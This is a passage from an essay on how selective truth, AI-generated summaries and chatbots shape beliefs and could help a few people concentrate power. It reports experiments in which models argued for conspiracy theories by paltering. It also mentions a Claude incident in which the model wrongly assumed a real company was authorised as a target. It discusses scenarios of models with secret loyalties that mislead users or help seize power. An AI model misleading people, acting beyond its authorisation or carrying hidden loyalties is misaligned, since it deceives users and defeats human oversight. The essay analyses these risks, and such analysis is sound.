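The summaries had a weaker effect on what people intended to do and which policies they supported. Summaries about harms shifted both by a little over 0.2 standard deviations. Summaries about benefits shifted them by 0.09 and 0.04 respectively, too little to distinguish from chance. The difference between the two kinds of summary was also within the range of chance, so these results don't show that warnings work better than reassurance.

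A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle, but placement made no clear difference to intentions or policy views. Summaries about benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the issue. Summaries also tended to have more effect on people who trusted AI. People often search for things they don't know much about, so the participants who were influenced least may be the least typical of real searchers.

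However, Xu and colleagues deliberately wrote one-sided summaries. Most real summaries probably mention both benefits and harms, which should make their effect smaller. The participants also had not asked the question themselves. Someone deciding whether to take a medicine may read further, or may be in a hurry and stop at the summary. Agarwal and Sen's finding on lost clicks suggests that many people stop there.

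### Chatbots that argue for a conspiracy theory

Unlike a summary, a chatbot can answer objections. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that aircraft spray chemicals to control people's behaviour, and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with an AI model instructed to argue for or against it, and rated their belief again. An automated check classified 91 percent of the theories as false.

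The table gives the average change in belief. In every row except the third, the researchers allowed the model to make things up.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | Claims rated false when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o as sold | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
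| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

GPT-4o was about as good at spreading a conspiracy theory as at refuting one, and OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. Participants did not notice which version was misleading them. They rated both versions of the first model about equally unbiased, and rated the one arguing for the theory higher on the quality of its arguments and on telling them something new. This may be because they had picked theories they already found plausible, so that version was agreeing with them.

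The third row is the most relevant to selective truth. Telling the model to use only accurate claims cut the increase in belief from 11.9 points to 4.55, while barely reducing how well it refuted theories. Part of the drop came from the 14.8 percent of these conversations in which the model effectively refused to argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it as it went through the facts. Belief in those conversations fell by an average of 14.4 points. For the overall average to be 4.55, belief in the other 85.2 percent must have risen by an average of about 7.8 points (0.852 × 7.8 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.5).

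By Costello and colleagues' own figures, about 4.1 points of the 7.35-point drop came from weaker arguments and about 3.3 from refusals, although they attribute the drop largely to refusals. The split is rough, because the model probably refused most often on the theories that were hardest to defend.

A chatbot that followed its instructions and made mostly accurate claims still raised belief by nearly 8 points, about two thirds as much as a chatbot that was free to lie. Costello and colleagues think it did so by paltering, which here meant picking out suggestive facts, leaving out context and putting true claims side by side to imply something false. Some of the effect may have come from the 5.9 percent of claims that were false despite the instructions. But even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 5.1 points. In the most accurate quarter of conversations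 with the standard version of GPT-4o, it rose by 11.5 points, almost as much as that model's average. These comparisons are less reliable than the main results, because theories with more real evidence behind them should lead to both more accurate claims and more persuasion.

Earlier experiments that Costello and colleagues cite suggest that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying many relevant facts. The conversations in their own experiments contained about 35 claims each, too many to look up while chatting. Looking them up would not help much against paltering anyway, since a palter misleads people with true claims.

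Corrections more than undid the persuasion in the experiments. After the first model had argued for a theory, participants had a second conversation in which they learned that the AI had misled them and saw its false claims rebutted. Their belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. But few people who get a slanted answer in everyday life will be told so minutes later and shown a rebuttal. Rebutting a false claim is also easier than supplying the context missing from a true one.

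Unlike the other models tested, GPT-5.2 complied in only 21 percent of conversations when told to promote a theory. It mostly argued against the theory instead, so belief in it fell by 14 points. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the contrast shows that developers could build a capable model that mostly refused to mislead people in this way, and that several leading companies had not.

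### When the reader is an AI system

AI systems also read selected facts, and many of their answers now depend on how they interpret other people's posts. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether true posts could lead a model to an unsupported conclusion. The study used 1,090 rumours from six news events, including the attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo and the Sydney café siege. For each rumour, a model read posts that were consistent with the known facts and together made the rumour seem plausible, though none presented it as established. The model then gave its own account of events before judging whether the posts supported the rumour.

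Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65 percent of the time. In the Charlie Hebdo case, posts said that the police officer Ahmed Merabet was present when the attack began, and later posts said that he had died. A model inferred that he was the first victim, although nothing in the posts gave the order of the deaths. In the Sydney case, posts mentioned hostages and a count of 13 people, and a model inferred that there were 13 hostages. People make similar mistakes, but a mistake in a model's summary can mislead everyone who reads it.

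Asking several copies of a model did not solve the problem. When five copies read the same posts and voted, the majority still accepted 60 to 75 percent of the rumours, depending on the group of models. Another model that saw the posts and all five reports accepted 58 to 70 percent. The copies had no independent evidence, so their agreement added little support for a rumour, as when two newspapers work from the same official file.

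Most of the models were old or small by late 2026, and the best current ones may do better, but they are not immune. Hu and colleagues mention one of the Claude incidents that Anthropic reported this year, in which the model concluded that a real company was part of an authorised security exercise. The model had correctly observed that the company's name resembled the fictional target's and that its systems were reachable from the exercise network, but neither fact meant that anyone had given permission.

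Hu and colleagues propose using a separate program to judge whether each post, if accurate, would establish a claim or merely make it more plausible. Reports of delayed flights and crowded terminals make it more plausible that an airport has closed, but only something like an official closure notice establishes it. If the posts strongly suggest a claim but none establishes it, the program warns the model, which may then answer "uncertain".

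The check raised four models' accuracy by 11 to 29 percentage points on the original events, and by 6 to 14 points when the researchers replaced the real names with fictional ones and generated new posts. With the check, accuracy was 68 to 77 percent in the fictional version and lower in the original. A model that never accepted a claim would have scored 66 percent, because the test contained 158 rumours and 80 true claims, and "uncertain" counted as correct for a rumour. The gains may therefore partly reflect a general reluctance to accept claims.

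The program also found direct support for only 39 percent of the true claims in the original version, compared with 6 percent of the rumours. It looks for a single post that settles a claim, so it misses conclusions that follow from several posts together. Hu and colleagues suggest extending it to link each step of an argument to the post that supports it. That would be more useful, because much honest reasoning combines facts that prove little separately.

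### From experiments to everyday life

Several of these experiments gave people information they might never have looked for. Broockman and Kalla paid viewers to watch a channel they disliked, and Costello and colleagues asked participants to talk to a chatbot. In Beijing, free access to foreign news changed very little until Chen and Yang paid students to read it. Effects are therefore likely to be smaller when people choose for themselves. This concern applies less to feeds and search summaries, which people see without choosing them. Three quarters of the X users were already on the algorithmic feed when the study began, so any shift the feed caused in them may have happened years earlier.

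The experiments were also short. In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026), one of the researchers who studied X agrees that the effects were small by the usual standards, but points out that they appeared after only seven weeks, while people use such feeds for years. The effect may not grow at the same rate every year, since it could level off once the most persuadable users have changed their views. The changes in the Fox viewers' opinions faded when they went back to Fox, while the X users who had followed new accounts kept seeing posts from those accounts. A change of opinion probably lasts about as long as the selection of information that produced it. If so, a company that supplies someone's information every day has an advantage over a campaign that reaches them once.

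A small average effect can still matter when one system reaches many people. If an AI assistant with 10 million users in a country changed the minds of one in 200 on some question, that would be 50,000 people, enough to decide a close election. But people who change their opinion may not change their vote. The Fox viewers who came to think less of Trump voted much as they would have anyway. Most experiments also compare people shown one selection of facts with people shown none, whereas in an election campaign the other side usually responds. Small effects are most worrying where nobody presents the other side, for example if most people's private conversations with AI systems share the same slant.

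People also vary widely around the average. Costello and colleagues compared belief in a theory after arguments for it with belief after arguments against it. The difference was about 39 points in the most persuadable quarter of participants and 17.5 in the least persuadable quarter. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent AI users were somewhat harder to persuade. Political views and age made no reliable difference.

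The same persuasive power does good when the facts are right. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people who heard the case against their conspiracy theory moved at least 40 points away from it, while 7 percent of those who heard the case for theirs moved as far towards it. The last experiment also asked participants what they would post on social media. Among those who heard the case against a theory, the share who would publicly support it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publicly oppose it rose by 22. The case for a theory had much less effect on what people would post, even where it had changed what they privately believed. Posting puts a person's reputation at risk in a way that a private conversation with a chatbot does not, and Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care over a claim when their reputation depends on it.

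## How control over information could help a few people take and keep power

Writing about Peru, McMillan and Zoido argued that someone who objects to a ruler may stay quiet unless she expects others to join her. Control over information may therefore contribute to power concentration, where a small group makes the important decisions and others cannot check it.

To resist a power grab, people have to notice it, judge that it goes against their interests, and know that enough others agree. Selective truth can interfere with all three. Suppose a president moves the body that runs elections into his own office. The decree appears in the official gazette, but news summaries leave it out, so most people never notice. Those who ask an AI system about it learn, correctly, that the change saves money and that some other countries do the same, so fewer of them object. Those who still object each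 read their answer in private, so they can't tell how many people agree with them.

Whether people resist an illegal order can depend on what they think others know. Suppose 100 senior officials receive such an order. The president will back down if at least 60 refuse, but otherwise he will dismiss those who did. All 100 learn from their own sources that the order is illegal, and each would refuse if sure that enough colleagues would too. But if each guesses that only half of the others know, they all expect about 50 refusals at most, and they all obey. If a court ruled on television that the order was illegal, they would learn nothing new about the law, but each would know that the others had heard the ruling. The order's illegality would then be what game theorists call common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

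### Coups as coordination games

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh used data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants to explain why about half of all coups fail. According to Good Authority's review, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. Officers mainly want to avoid fighting one another, so each tries to join the side that the rest of the army will choose. This differs from the common views of a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as a kind of election, which the more popular side wins.

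Plotters therefore try to persuade officers that the coup has already succeeded. Singh calls this "making a fact", and Australian Outlook describes it as bluffing officers into believing most of the army has changed sides. The traditional method is to seize the main radio station and broadcast from it. In GZERO Media's *Why Juan Guaidó's coup failed*, Singh explains that the broadcast is meant for soldiers, not the public. It works because every officer who hears it knows the others are hearing it too.

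At dawn one day in April 2019, the Venezuelan opposition leader Guaidó announced on Twitter that he was trying to bring down President Nicolás Maduro. In an interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), Singh pointed out that officers who saw the post could not know how many other officers had seen it. Most would have avoided following Guaidó's account because military intelligence could punish them. The soldiers behind Guaidó in his video were also low-ranking, so they were weak evidence that the army had changed sides. Singh made a similar criticism of the failed Turkish coup of 2016 in WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook*. A coup has to look inevitable, so plotters need to take over the main stations and shut down the rest.

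The theory explains these failures well, but the evidence for it also fits the battle theory. Coups by senior officers succeed more often, which could be because senior officers can more credibly claim to have the army behind them or because they command more troops. Likewise, plotters who hold the radio station may already have been winning when they took it.

Edward Luttwak writes in the preface to the 2016 edition of *Coup d'État*, his handbook on coups, that plotters now gain little by seizing "the radio station". Even a very small country may have a dozen broadcasters, and broadcasting matters less than it did before social media.

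AI systems that answer each person privately would be even less useful to coup plotters than Twitter was. Plotters need many people to change sides together, but an officer whose assistant reports that the coup has won doesn't know what other officers have heard. The same privacy helps a ruler already in office, who only needs his opponents not to find out how many of them there are. This is an inference from Singh's theory, not something he measured. The inference doesn't hold where a company can send every user the same notice at once, which is close to a national broadcast.

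### Do attacks on free expression come early?

When a democracy declines, the checks that parliaments, courts and other state bodies place on the government usually weaken first, then the media and civil society, and finally elections. Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues found this order in 69 episodes of democratic decline between 1900 and 2021, using 31 indicators (*Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization*, 2022), and again in a revised set of 63 episodes (*How Autocratization Unfolds*, 2025). In the 2022 study, they had expected the media and civil society to weaken first. If controlling information helps rulers escape other checks, they should attack the media earlier than these studies found.

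The order varied between countries and periods. The media and civil society tended to weaken earlier where people had lived under democracy for longer. The researchers had predicted this, because long-established institutions are harder to attack directly. In the current wave of decline, which they date from 1994, the media and civil society weakened later than in previous periods.

Attacks on expression are common, whether or not they come early. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 44 countries where freedom of expression was getting worse, compared with 22 where elections were. It also classified 44 countries as moving away from democracy. Governments censored the media in 32 of those, which made censorship the most common tactic. The report's publisher, the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, describes free expression as the most common target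 of governments moving away from democracy over the past 25 years. Freedom House, which compiles a separate index, reports in *After 20 Years of Global Decline, These Basic Freedoms Have Been Hit Hardest* that media freedom, personal expression and due process have fallen most. The United States in 2025 is a partial exception, because Nord and colleagues found that the limits Congress places on the president fell most there.

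These figures depend heavily on experts' ratings. FREE Policy Briefs describes a 2023 study by Little and Meng, who looked at objective measures such as how often incumbents lose elections. They found no sign of a global decline in democracy, and suggested that gloomy accounts of democracy may have influenced the experts' ratings. The ratings and the objective measures both showed a decline in Hungary, Poland and Venezuela.

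Some of the state checks that weaken first are ones that uncover information. Sato and colleagues report that episodes which began with attacks on parliament's ability to investigate, or on other oversight of the government, typically ended with the collapse of democracy. But 62 of their 69 episodes ended that way, which left only seven in which democracy survived for comparison. The historical record supports fairly well the claim that rulers who dismantle a democracy restrict the media before they undermine elections, but it doesn't establish that they succeeded because of those restrictions.

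### What it costs to silence a story

Montesinos had to bribe all of Peru's large television channels because any one of them could have exposed him. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models this problem in general terms. In the model, a ruler may be good or bad, and if he is bad, the news outlets may find proof of it. He can then offer each outlet money or favours to keep quiet. The outlets that publish share the resulting audience equally.

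Suppose a story is worth $2 million to an outlet that has it alone, and staying in office is worth $20 million to the ruler. Giving an outlet a dollar's worth of benefit costs him $1.50, because he has to get round laws and risk prosecution. If seven outlets all published the story, each would earn only about $290,000. But to silence them all, the ruler has to offer each one $2 million, at a cost to himself of $3 million, because an outlet could earn that $2 million by publishing while the other six kept quiet.

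| Independent outlets | Earnings of each if all publish | Cost of silencing them all | Does the ruler pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 million | $3 million | Yes |
| 3 | $670,000 | $9 million | Yes |
| 6 | $330,000 | $18 million | Yes |
| 7 | $290,000 | $21 million | No |
| 12 | $170,000 | $36 million | No |

The ruler silences the press if nτa is no more than r, where n is the number of outlets, a is what the story is worth to an outlet that has it alone, τ is the ruler's cost of delivering a dollar of benefit, and r is the value of staying in office. If outlets accepted only the earnings they actually gave up, silence would cost this ruler $3 million regardless of how many outlets there were.

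People who discount a biased source can avoid false confidence, but they still lack the facts it withholds. This is true even of the fully rational voters in this model. Suppose half of all politicians are good and a free press catches a bad one 80 percent of the time. With a free press, the probability of a good leader in the next term is 70 percent: 50 percent from good incumbents, plus 20 percent from bad ones whom the press catches and voters replace with someone good (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5). With a silenced press, it is 50 percent. Voters know they can't infer anything from the silence, but they have no reason to think that a challenger would be any better.

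A ruler can also silence a market with many outlets. Suppose each outlet in the example has a 50 percent chance of finding proof against a bad ruler and costs $250,000 to set up. Audiences alone would support four outlets, and the ruler can afford to silence four. Two more will then open because each can expect an average of $1 million in hush money if the ruler is bad. A seventh would make silencing them all too expensive, so the ruler would pay none of them. In another version of the model, outlets choose how much to spend on investigation, and the ruler silences only the good ones.

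Who owns a news outlet affects how easily a ruler can do the owner favours. Until 2003, the FIAT group controlled two of Italy's top three national newspapers and could gain from limits on car imports, subsidies for car buyers and spending on roads. Besley and Prat expect owners with other businesses to be easier to influence than independent ones.

Besley and Prat also compared 88 countries. Heads of government had been in office for an average of 12.4 years where the state owned a large share of the newspapers, and 5.2 years elsewhere. The averages were 10.8 years where a few newspapers dominated the market, and 5.3 years elsewhere. They warn that these differences don't establish a cause. A long-serving leader also has more time to acquire newspapers.

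The model's most doubtful assumption is that every voter learns of a story if one outlet publishes it. Channel N's tape of Montesinos reached most Peruvians only because the large channels then showed it too. In China, slowing down a website can keep most people from reading what it publishes. A ruler who can stop a story from spreading doesn't need to bribe the outlet that published it.

### When many products use the same AI model

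The cost of buying silence depends on how many people or firms could separately decide to break it. Suppose people get their news through 50 AI products that all run on three companies' models. If the companies make those models avoid a subject, the ruler in the example has to pay for the silence of three outlets instead of 50, which costs $9 million instead of $150 million. A product is partly independent if its maker can add instructions and sources of its own, but the maker would first have to notice that something was missing.

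AI companies also have less to gain than newspapers from breaking a story. A story can win a newspaper readers, but people are unlikely to subscribe to a chatbot because of one answer, so an AI company gives up little revenue by staying silent. But a company caught hiding a scandal could lose many users, and its rivals would be glad to publicise it. Like FIAT, companies that sell to governments or need their permits are easy for officials to reward.

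Competition between AI firms is a serious objection to this argument. If one firm's model avoids a subject, a rival's may not. Open models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to suppress, because thousands of people may have copies and paying the developer can't recall them. Complete control is therefore unlikely as long as several good models are available. But an open model helps only the people who use it, and it still needs a search index or some other source to find today's news. Several models can also share a slant even if their makers haven't agreed to it, as when American and Chinese developers collect the same official text for training.

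AI systems mostly repeat what reporters find, so the number of newspapers that investigate still matters. A ruler could silence the few that do, or let them publish and arrange for AI systems to leave out their reporting. Besley and Prat's logic applies in both cases, but they wrote long before chatbots, and extending their cost formula to AI companies is still conjecture.

### Epistemic interference

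Besley and Prat's ruler wants to hide a particular fact. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, worries more broadly about the erosion, deliberate or not, of most people's ability to understand events and coordinate in their own interest. In *Extreme power concentration*, written for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, she calls this epistemic interference. It is one of three ways she thinks AI could concentrate power. The others are power grabs, in which someone uses AI to seize an institution, and wealth so great that its owners can ignore institutions.

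Hadshar gives several possible causes of epistemic interference. Companies and governments may keep their AI work secret, either to hide a bid for power or because they can't describe the work without giving away sensitive details. Some of this has already happened, since companies use models they have not released. Events may also move so fast that only people with the best AI systems can follow them. Whether this happens depends on how quickly AI improves and how many people can use it.

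Biased AI advisers could also help a few people take and keep power. As people come to rely on AI to make sense of the world, its advice may subtly favour the company that built it, whether the company trained it to or never checked for bias. There is good evidence that models can be slanted and that their owners sometimes add the slant, but much less that people would follow slanted advice on a question as important as who should govern them.

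Powerful people could also aim persuasion at individuals. Hadshar imagines a separate campaign for each member of Congress, offering arguments, money and superhuman AI help with re-election. She says nobody knows how well this would work, and AI persuasion has mostly had modest effects in experiments. But those experiments measured changes of opinion, and a power grab may only require that people hear about it too late. Censorship can keep people uninformed without persuading them of anything. The Beijing students who had no foreign news knew less about censored events.

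Hadshar writes that epistemic interference "in isolation probably won't lead to extreme AI-enabled power concentration", and she considers it the least studied of the three routes. In *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing the article, she adds that she found "surprisingly little analysis" of how it could happen concretely, how much it would matter or how to stop it. She also has a reasonable but so far unproven suspicion that epistemic interference has an early point of no return, because people who can no longer make sense of events will probably lose the other contests too.

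In an 80,000 Hours interview, Zershaaneh Qureshi raised some of the main objections with Hadshar. Research by Hugo Mercier and others suggests that most people still get their news from trusted mainstream sources and are hard to persuade of falsehoods. Hadshar replied that she expects AI systems to come between people and those sources. Qureshi also doubted that anyone would trust ChatGPT's account of its own developer. Hadshar answered that people once had the same reason to distrust the internet and learned which parts of it to believe. If AI systems became grossly biased, people might stop using them, so she worries more about a bias too slight to drive users away.

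She also thinks the wider public may matter less than some smaller groups that check power, such as journalists and judges. This strengthens the argument because there are fewer people to mislead, but it also weakens it because journalists compare sources for a living and judges normally hear from both sides. Judges would lose some of that protection if both sides' lawyers and the judge's clerks all researched the case with the same model.

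Qureshi's broadest objection was that almost nobody wants extreme power concentration, and that even most people who are powerful now don't want it. Hadshar agrees that this is a reason for hope, but notes that people can vote on other issues. Even without being deceived, people who have lost their jobs to AI may, for example, vote for whoever promises the largest state payments and give little thought to checks on power.

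### AI that helps people find out more

AI could also make secrets harder to keep. *The Erosion of Secrecy Under AI-Enhanced Surveillance* argues that phones, doorbell cameras and other devices record so much that a false account of an event has to agree with many independent records. AI makes those records easier to compare, so a lie that once had to fool a few reporters might have to match thousands of files. This argument seems right for events that leave physical traces, such as troop movements, but is less convincing for a private agreement between two executives.

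The argument depends on different people controlling the cameras, the data and the computers. If one government or company controls most of them, it can decide which records anyone compares. Even if control stays divided, *The Erosion of Secrecy Under AI-Enhanced Surveillance* predicts that powerful people will turn from hiding facts to directing attention by choosing which facts come first and which words describe them. Better lie detection would then make selective truth more common.

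Hadshar also expects AI to improve people's understanding of the world, but she worries that it will improve some people's much more than others'. Large companies and governments have more data and can pay for millions of copies of the best models, some of which they may never release. Citizens could be better informed than anyone was in 2020 and still understand far less than the people whose power they are trying to check. We can only guess how large that gap will become, though strong open models would keep it smaller.

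### Filtered briefings and secret loyalties

Leaders also depend on other people to select information for them. A minister who has twenty minutes for a 300-page file reads a summary, and whoever writes it can influence her decision without lying. In her article, Hadshar imagines a council of officials and executives that oversees all American AI development in the 2030s. One company provides the council's computer systems. AI models draft most of the proposals and assess the options, and the company's security rules help determine what other members see. When the president tries to block a merger, the council's economic models predict collapse and a loss to China, and he drops the idea.

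The scenario is fiction and isn't evidence that anything like it will happen, but its mechanism is more plausible than the particular events it describes. A newspaper's readers can see what its rivals print, whereas a confidential briefing has few readers and no public critics. Company boards have a similar problem if the chief executive chooses the AI system that summarises staff complaints for them.

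Governments can protect themselves by asking for a second opinion. Ministries compete with one another, and parliaments can hire their own experts. Leaders who know their advisers have interests can weigh their advice accordingly. These safeguards work less well if rival ministries use the same AI model.

A model might also serve somebody other than its user, a danger Hadshar examined with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. A model with a secret loyalty behaves normally in everyday work but furthers the aims of a particular person or small group when it can. In her 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar describes a chief executive who has AI systems build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which then pass it on to their successors. If the company later supplies models to the government and the army, the executive could order those models to seize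 power or merely to ignore certain commands.

Long before any coup, an AI adviser secretly loyal to one person could leave out facts that would have led someone to investigate that person. Such an omission is harder to notice than a refused order. A head of state might not need secrecy, and could openly demand AI systems loyal to him personally instead of to the law.

So far, secret loyalty of this kind is conjecture. The unauthorised changes to Grok were far simpler than a hidden aim that lasts through several generations of models, and users still caught them. The loyalty would have to persist through retraining and escape detection by tests and by curious staff at the company. The plotter would also have to trust the model, and Hadshar points out that people who fear that AI might pursue aims of its own will be less willing to attempt a coup with it. Hadshar recommends auditing models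 for hidden loyalties and protecting employees who report them.

### Losing influence without a plot

People may lose influence without anyone plotting to take it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that gradual improvements in AI could erode human influence over society's main systems until the damage is catastrophic. They think ordinary incentives could cause this, without hostile AI or any single breakthrough.

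Information could play a part in such a process. A newspaper might replace reporters with AI because its rivals have, and a council might let AI summarise residents' letters because it has too few staff to read them. Each decision saves money and seems reasonable. After enough such decisions, AI systems would write much of what officials and the public read about each other. Officials could then stop hearing about problems that residents assume they have raised.

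It is hard to say what evidence would count against a forecast that humans will gradually lose power, because no single step looks like a disaster. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming both that AI will progress without interruption and that humans will gradually lose power. People may also object along the way, as readers do when a newspaper gets worse. The incentives to automate are real, but it is conjecture that they would keep pushing in the same direction for decades with no effective response.

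### Force, money and the people a ruler needs

Sceptics can fairly say that force and money decide who rules, and that information is secondary. Luttwak describes a coup as politics that needs guns "as an aid to persuasion". A government with loyal troops can survive much bad publicity, and a rich one can buy support from people who know exactly what it is doing. Fujimori's fall is evidence against this view, though one case can't settle the matter.

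Control over information has mattered to rulers largely because they have needed soldiers to obey, officials to carry out orders and workers to pay taxes, and people's beliefs affect whether they do these things. Hadshar expects AI to reduce this need. If machines can do the work of soldiers and civil servants, a small group could seize or hold power without persuading many people. Even citizens who understood what was happening would achieve nothing by striking, because the group would not need their labour.

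That prospect is uncertain, but the more completely AI replaces people, the less a ruler gains from misleading them. Control over information would therefore matter most before that happens, while soldiers and officials can still refuse orders and voters can still choose who gives them.

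## Whether people still think for themselves when a system selects their information

Someone who controls information can also use that control to help people. Suppose Maya gets all her health news from an AI assistant that tells her only true and useful things. The company behind it has set it to leave out true reports that tend to mislead ordinary readers, and Maya doesn't know this. When a newspaper reports that a healthy doctor died two weeks after a vaccination, as the Chicago Tribune did in 2021, she never hears about it. After a year, her beliefs about vaccines are more accurate than those of her neighbours, who saw the headline.

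A careful person who had read all the evidence would agree with the conclusion the company led Maya to. If something is wrong here, it isn't that her beliefs are false. Philosophers disagree about what else could be wrong, and some think nothing is.

### Relying on oneself and responding to reasons

Everyone depends on other people for evidence, so autonomy can't mean self-reliance. Maya's dependence on somebody else for her evidence doesn't by itself show that she isn't thinking for herself. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) repeats the philosopher John Hardwig's 1985 point that no one has the time or ability to master every subject. Even if Maya read the reports of vaccine trials herself, she would have to trust the people who collected the data.

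A more plausible view is that autonomous people respond to reasons and can revise their beliefs when the reasons change. Maya responds well to the reasons she has, but whether she could revise her beliefs depends on what the assistant would show her if a vaccine were dangerous.

Suppose 100 medicines each cause a public alarm, and 95 of them are safe. If Maya's assistant leaves out every alarming report, she will trust all 100 and be wrong about the five dangerous ones. A neighbour who sees all the reports might recognise all five dangerous medicines but wrongly distrust ten safe ones. Maya is right about 95 medicines and her neighbour about 90, but Maya would have trusted any medicine, however dangerous. An assistant that left out only the alarms that investigators had already explained would not have this fault.

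On this view, Maya's autonomy depends on the company's rule as well as her own reasoning. Examining her own thoughts wouldn't reveal which rule her assistant follows, because she would reason the same way under either.

### Withholding evidence for someone's own good

The philosopher Alvin Goldman coined the term "epistemic paternalism" in 1991. As *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism* explains, he meant cases in which someone who controls communication substitutes their own judgement for the audience's to improve what the audience believes. His main example was a judge who keeps a defendant's past crimes from the jury, because jurors tend to give such evidence too much weight. Goldman thought this could be justified, depending on who the controller was, how far the control extended and what rights citizens had.

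In *Epistemic Paternalism*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) gives the most thorough defence of epistemically paternalistic practices. He defines a practice as epistemically paternalistic if it interferes with people's freedom to inquire as they see fit, does so without consulting them, and aims to improve their beliefs. Maya's assistant meets all three conditions. He argues that people are biased and overestimate their own reasoning, so they see why others need help but not why they need it themselves. The people who most need a corrective will therefore not choose it.

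Ahlstrom-Vij thinks such a practice is justified only if it meets certain requirements. One is good evidence that the practice is likely to leave some people better informed and nobody worse informed. Another is that any other reasons, such as those concerning people's health, also favour the interference or at least don't count against it. Croce (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism, Personal Sovereignty, and One's Own Good*, explains that the second requirement is attractive because the person interfering needs to know only whether each reason counts for or against interfering, and doesn't have to weigh knowledge against, say, happiness.

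Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, is the main critic of this position. She points out that a competent adult's right to run their own inquiry is always a reason against interfering. Ahlstrom-Vij's requirement that no reason count against the practice therefore rules out every case. If he drops the requirement, he has to explain why better beliefs are valuable enough to override that right. If they are valuable because they improve people's lives, a paternalist should also mislead people whenever that helps them, for instance by exaggerating the dangers of drugs. If they are valuable in themselves, it is hard to see why this value should outweigh Maya's right to decide what she reads.

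Croce replies that even competent adults can be poor judges of a particular inquiry. He imagines a recruiter who doesn't know he is biased against women, so a colleague gives him applications without names. Maya may be in a similar position with frightening headlines. But nearly everyone has some bias they can't see, so this exception could cover most of the population. Croce admits he has no ready answer.

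Joshi (2025, Canadian Journal of Philosophy) sets autonomy aside and argues that withholding evidence to lead people to the truth often leaves them less well informed. In his example, Mustard knows that Wadsworth committed a murder and wants Peacock to reach the same conclusion, so he doesn't tell her that someone saw Scarlett leaving the house that evening. Peacock now believes the truth about the murder. But she also knows things about Scarlett's job and debts that Mustard does not, and the missing fact would have led her to realise that Scarlett was involved in an insurance fraud. Similarly, if Maya had a rare blood disorder, the report of the doctor's death might have led her to ask her own doctor a sensible question.

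Joshi's objection is strongest against officials and experts who address a large public they don't know. An assistant that has read Maya's medical records could predict much better what else a fact would mean to her. The company could therefore answer part of the objection, but only by learning more about her, which would increase its power over her.

Goldman's judge also differs from Maya's assistant in important ways. In their edited collection *Epistemic Paternalism*, Bernal and Axtell (2020) note that people who agree to serve as jurors accept the role's rules, including limits on what they may hear. The lawyers on both sides usually know what evidence the judge excluded, and can appeal. Maya has agreed to no such rules, and nobody represents her when the company decides what to leave out.

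The company could also have shown her the headline and added a sentence explaining that such a death can be a coincidence. Kitsik argues in *Epistemic Paternalism via Conceptual Engineering* that people can reasonably object to someone steering their beliefs when that person could have informed or persuaded them openly. The objection holds even if openness takes more resources and works less well, though a large enough benefit may outweigh it. This seems the best reply to the paternalist in Maya's case, because the explanation is so short. The reply doesn't require the assistant to show her everything. Joshi thinks a summary does not interfere with anyone's inquiry if it represents the evidence fairly and leaves the rest accessible, but he accepts that the boundary is vague, for instance when an awkward finding appears only in a late footnote.

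### Should an expert's word replace one's own reasons?

Suppose the assistant now gives Maya its own verdict on, say, whether a treatment works. She could adopt the verdict and set her own reasons aside, or treat it as one strong reason among others. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends the first policy toward human experts. She argues that if an authority is more reliable than you, mixing in your own reasons will only make you less accurate.

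A simple calculation shows how strong this argument is. Suppose the assistant answers about 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, Maya answers about 70 percent correctly on her own, and their mistakes are independent.

| | Maya right | Maya wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 63% | 27% |
| Assistant wrong | 7% | 3% |

If Maya always adopts the assistant's answer, she will be right 90 percent of the time. If she keeps her own answer in a random half of their disagreements, she will be right only 80 percent of the time.

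But she could weigh her reasons better than this. The assistant is right in 27 of the 34 cases where she and the assistant disagree (79 percent), and their shared answer is right in 63 of the 66 cases where they agree (95 percent). If she weighed the evidence well, she would still accept all of the assistant's answers here, but she would be more confident in those she agreed with. She would also notice the rare case in which she knew something decisive, such as an allergy she had never mentioned.

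Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this dispute to AI and favours weighing an AI's output alongside one's own reasons. He thinks the standard objections to replacing those reasons are even stronger for AI than for human experts. Jennifer Lackey objects that replacing them can trap people in a community with bad authorities, because they have set aside the reasons that might have made them doubt those authorities. Christoph Jäger objects that people give up their own grounds for a belief and may get no understanding in return. Lange adds that an impressive record can lead users to assume that an AI system has already considered whatever they know.

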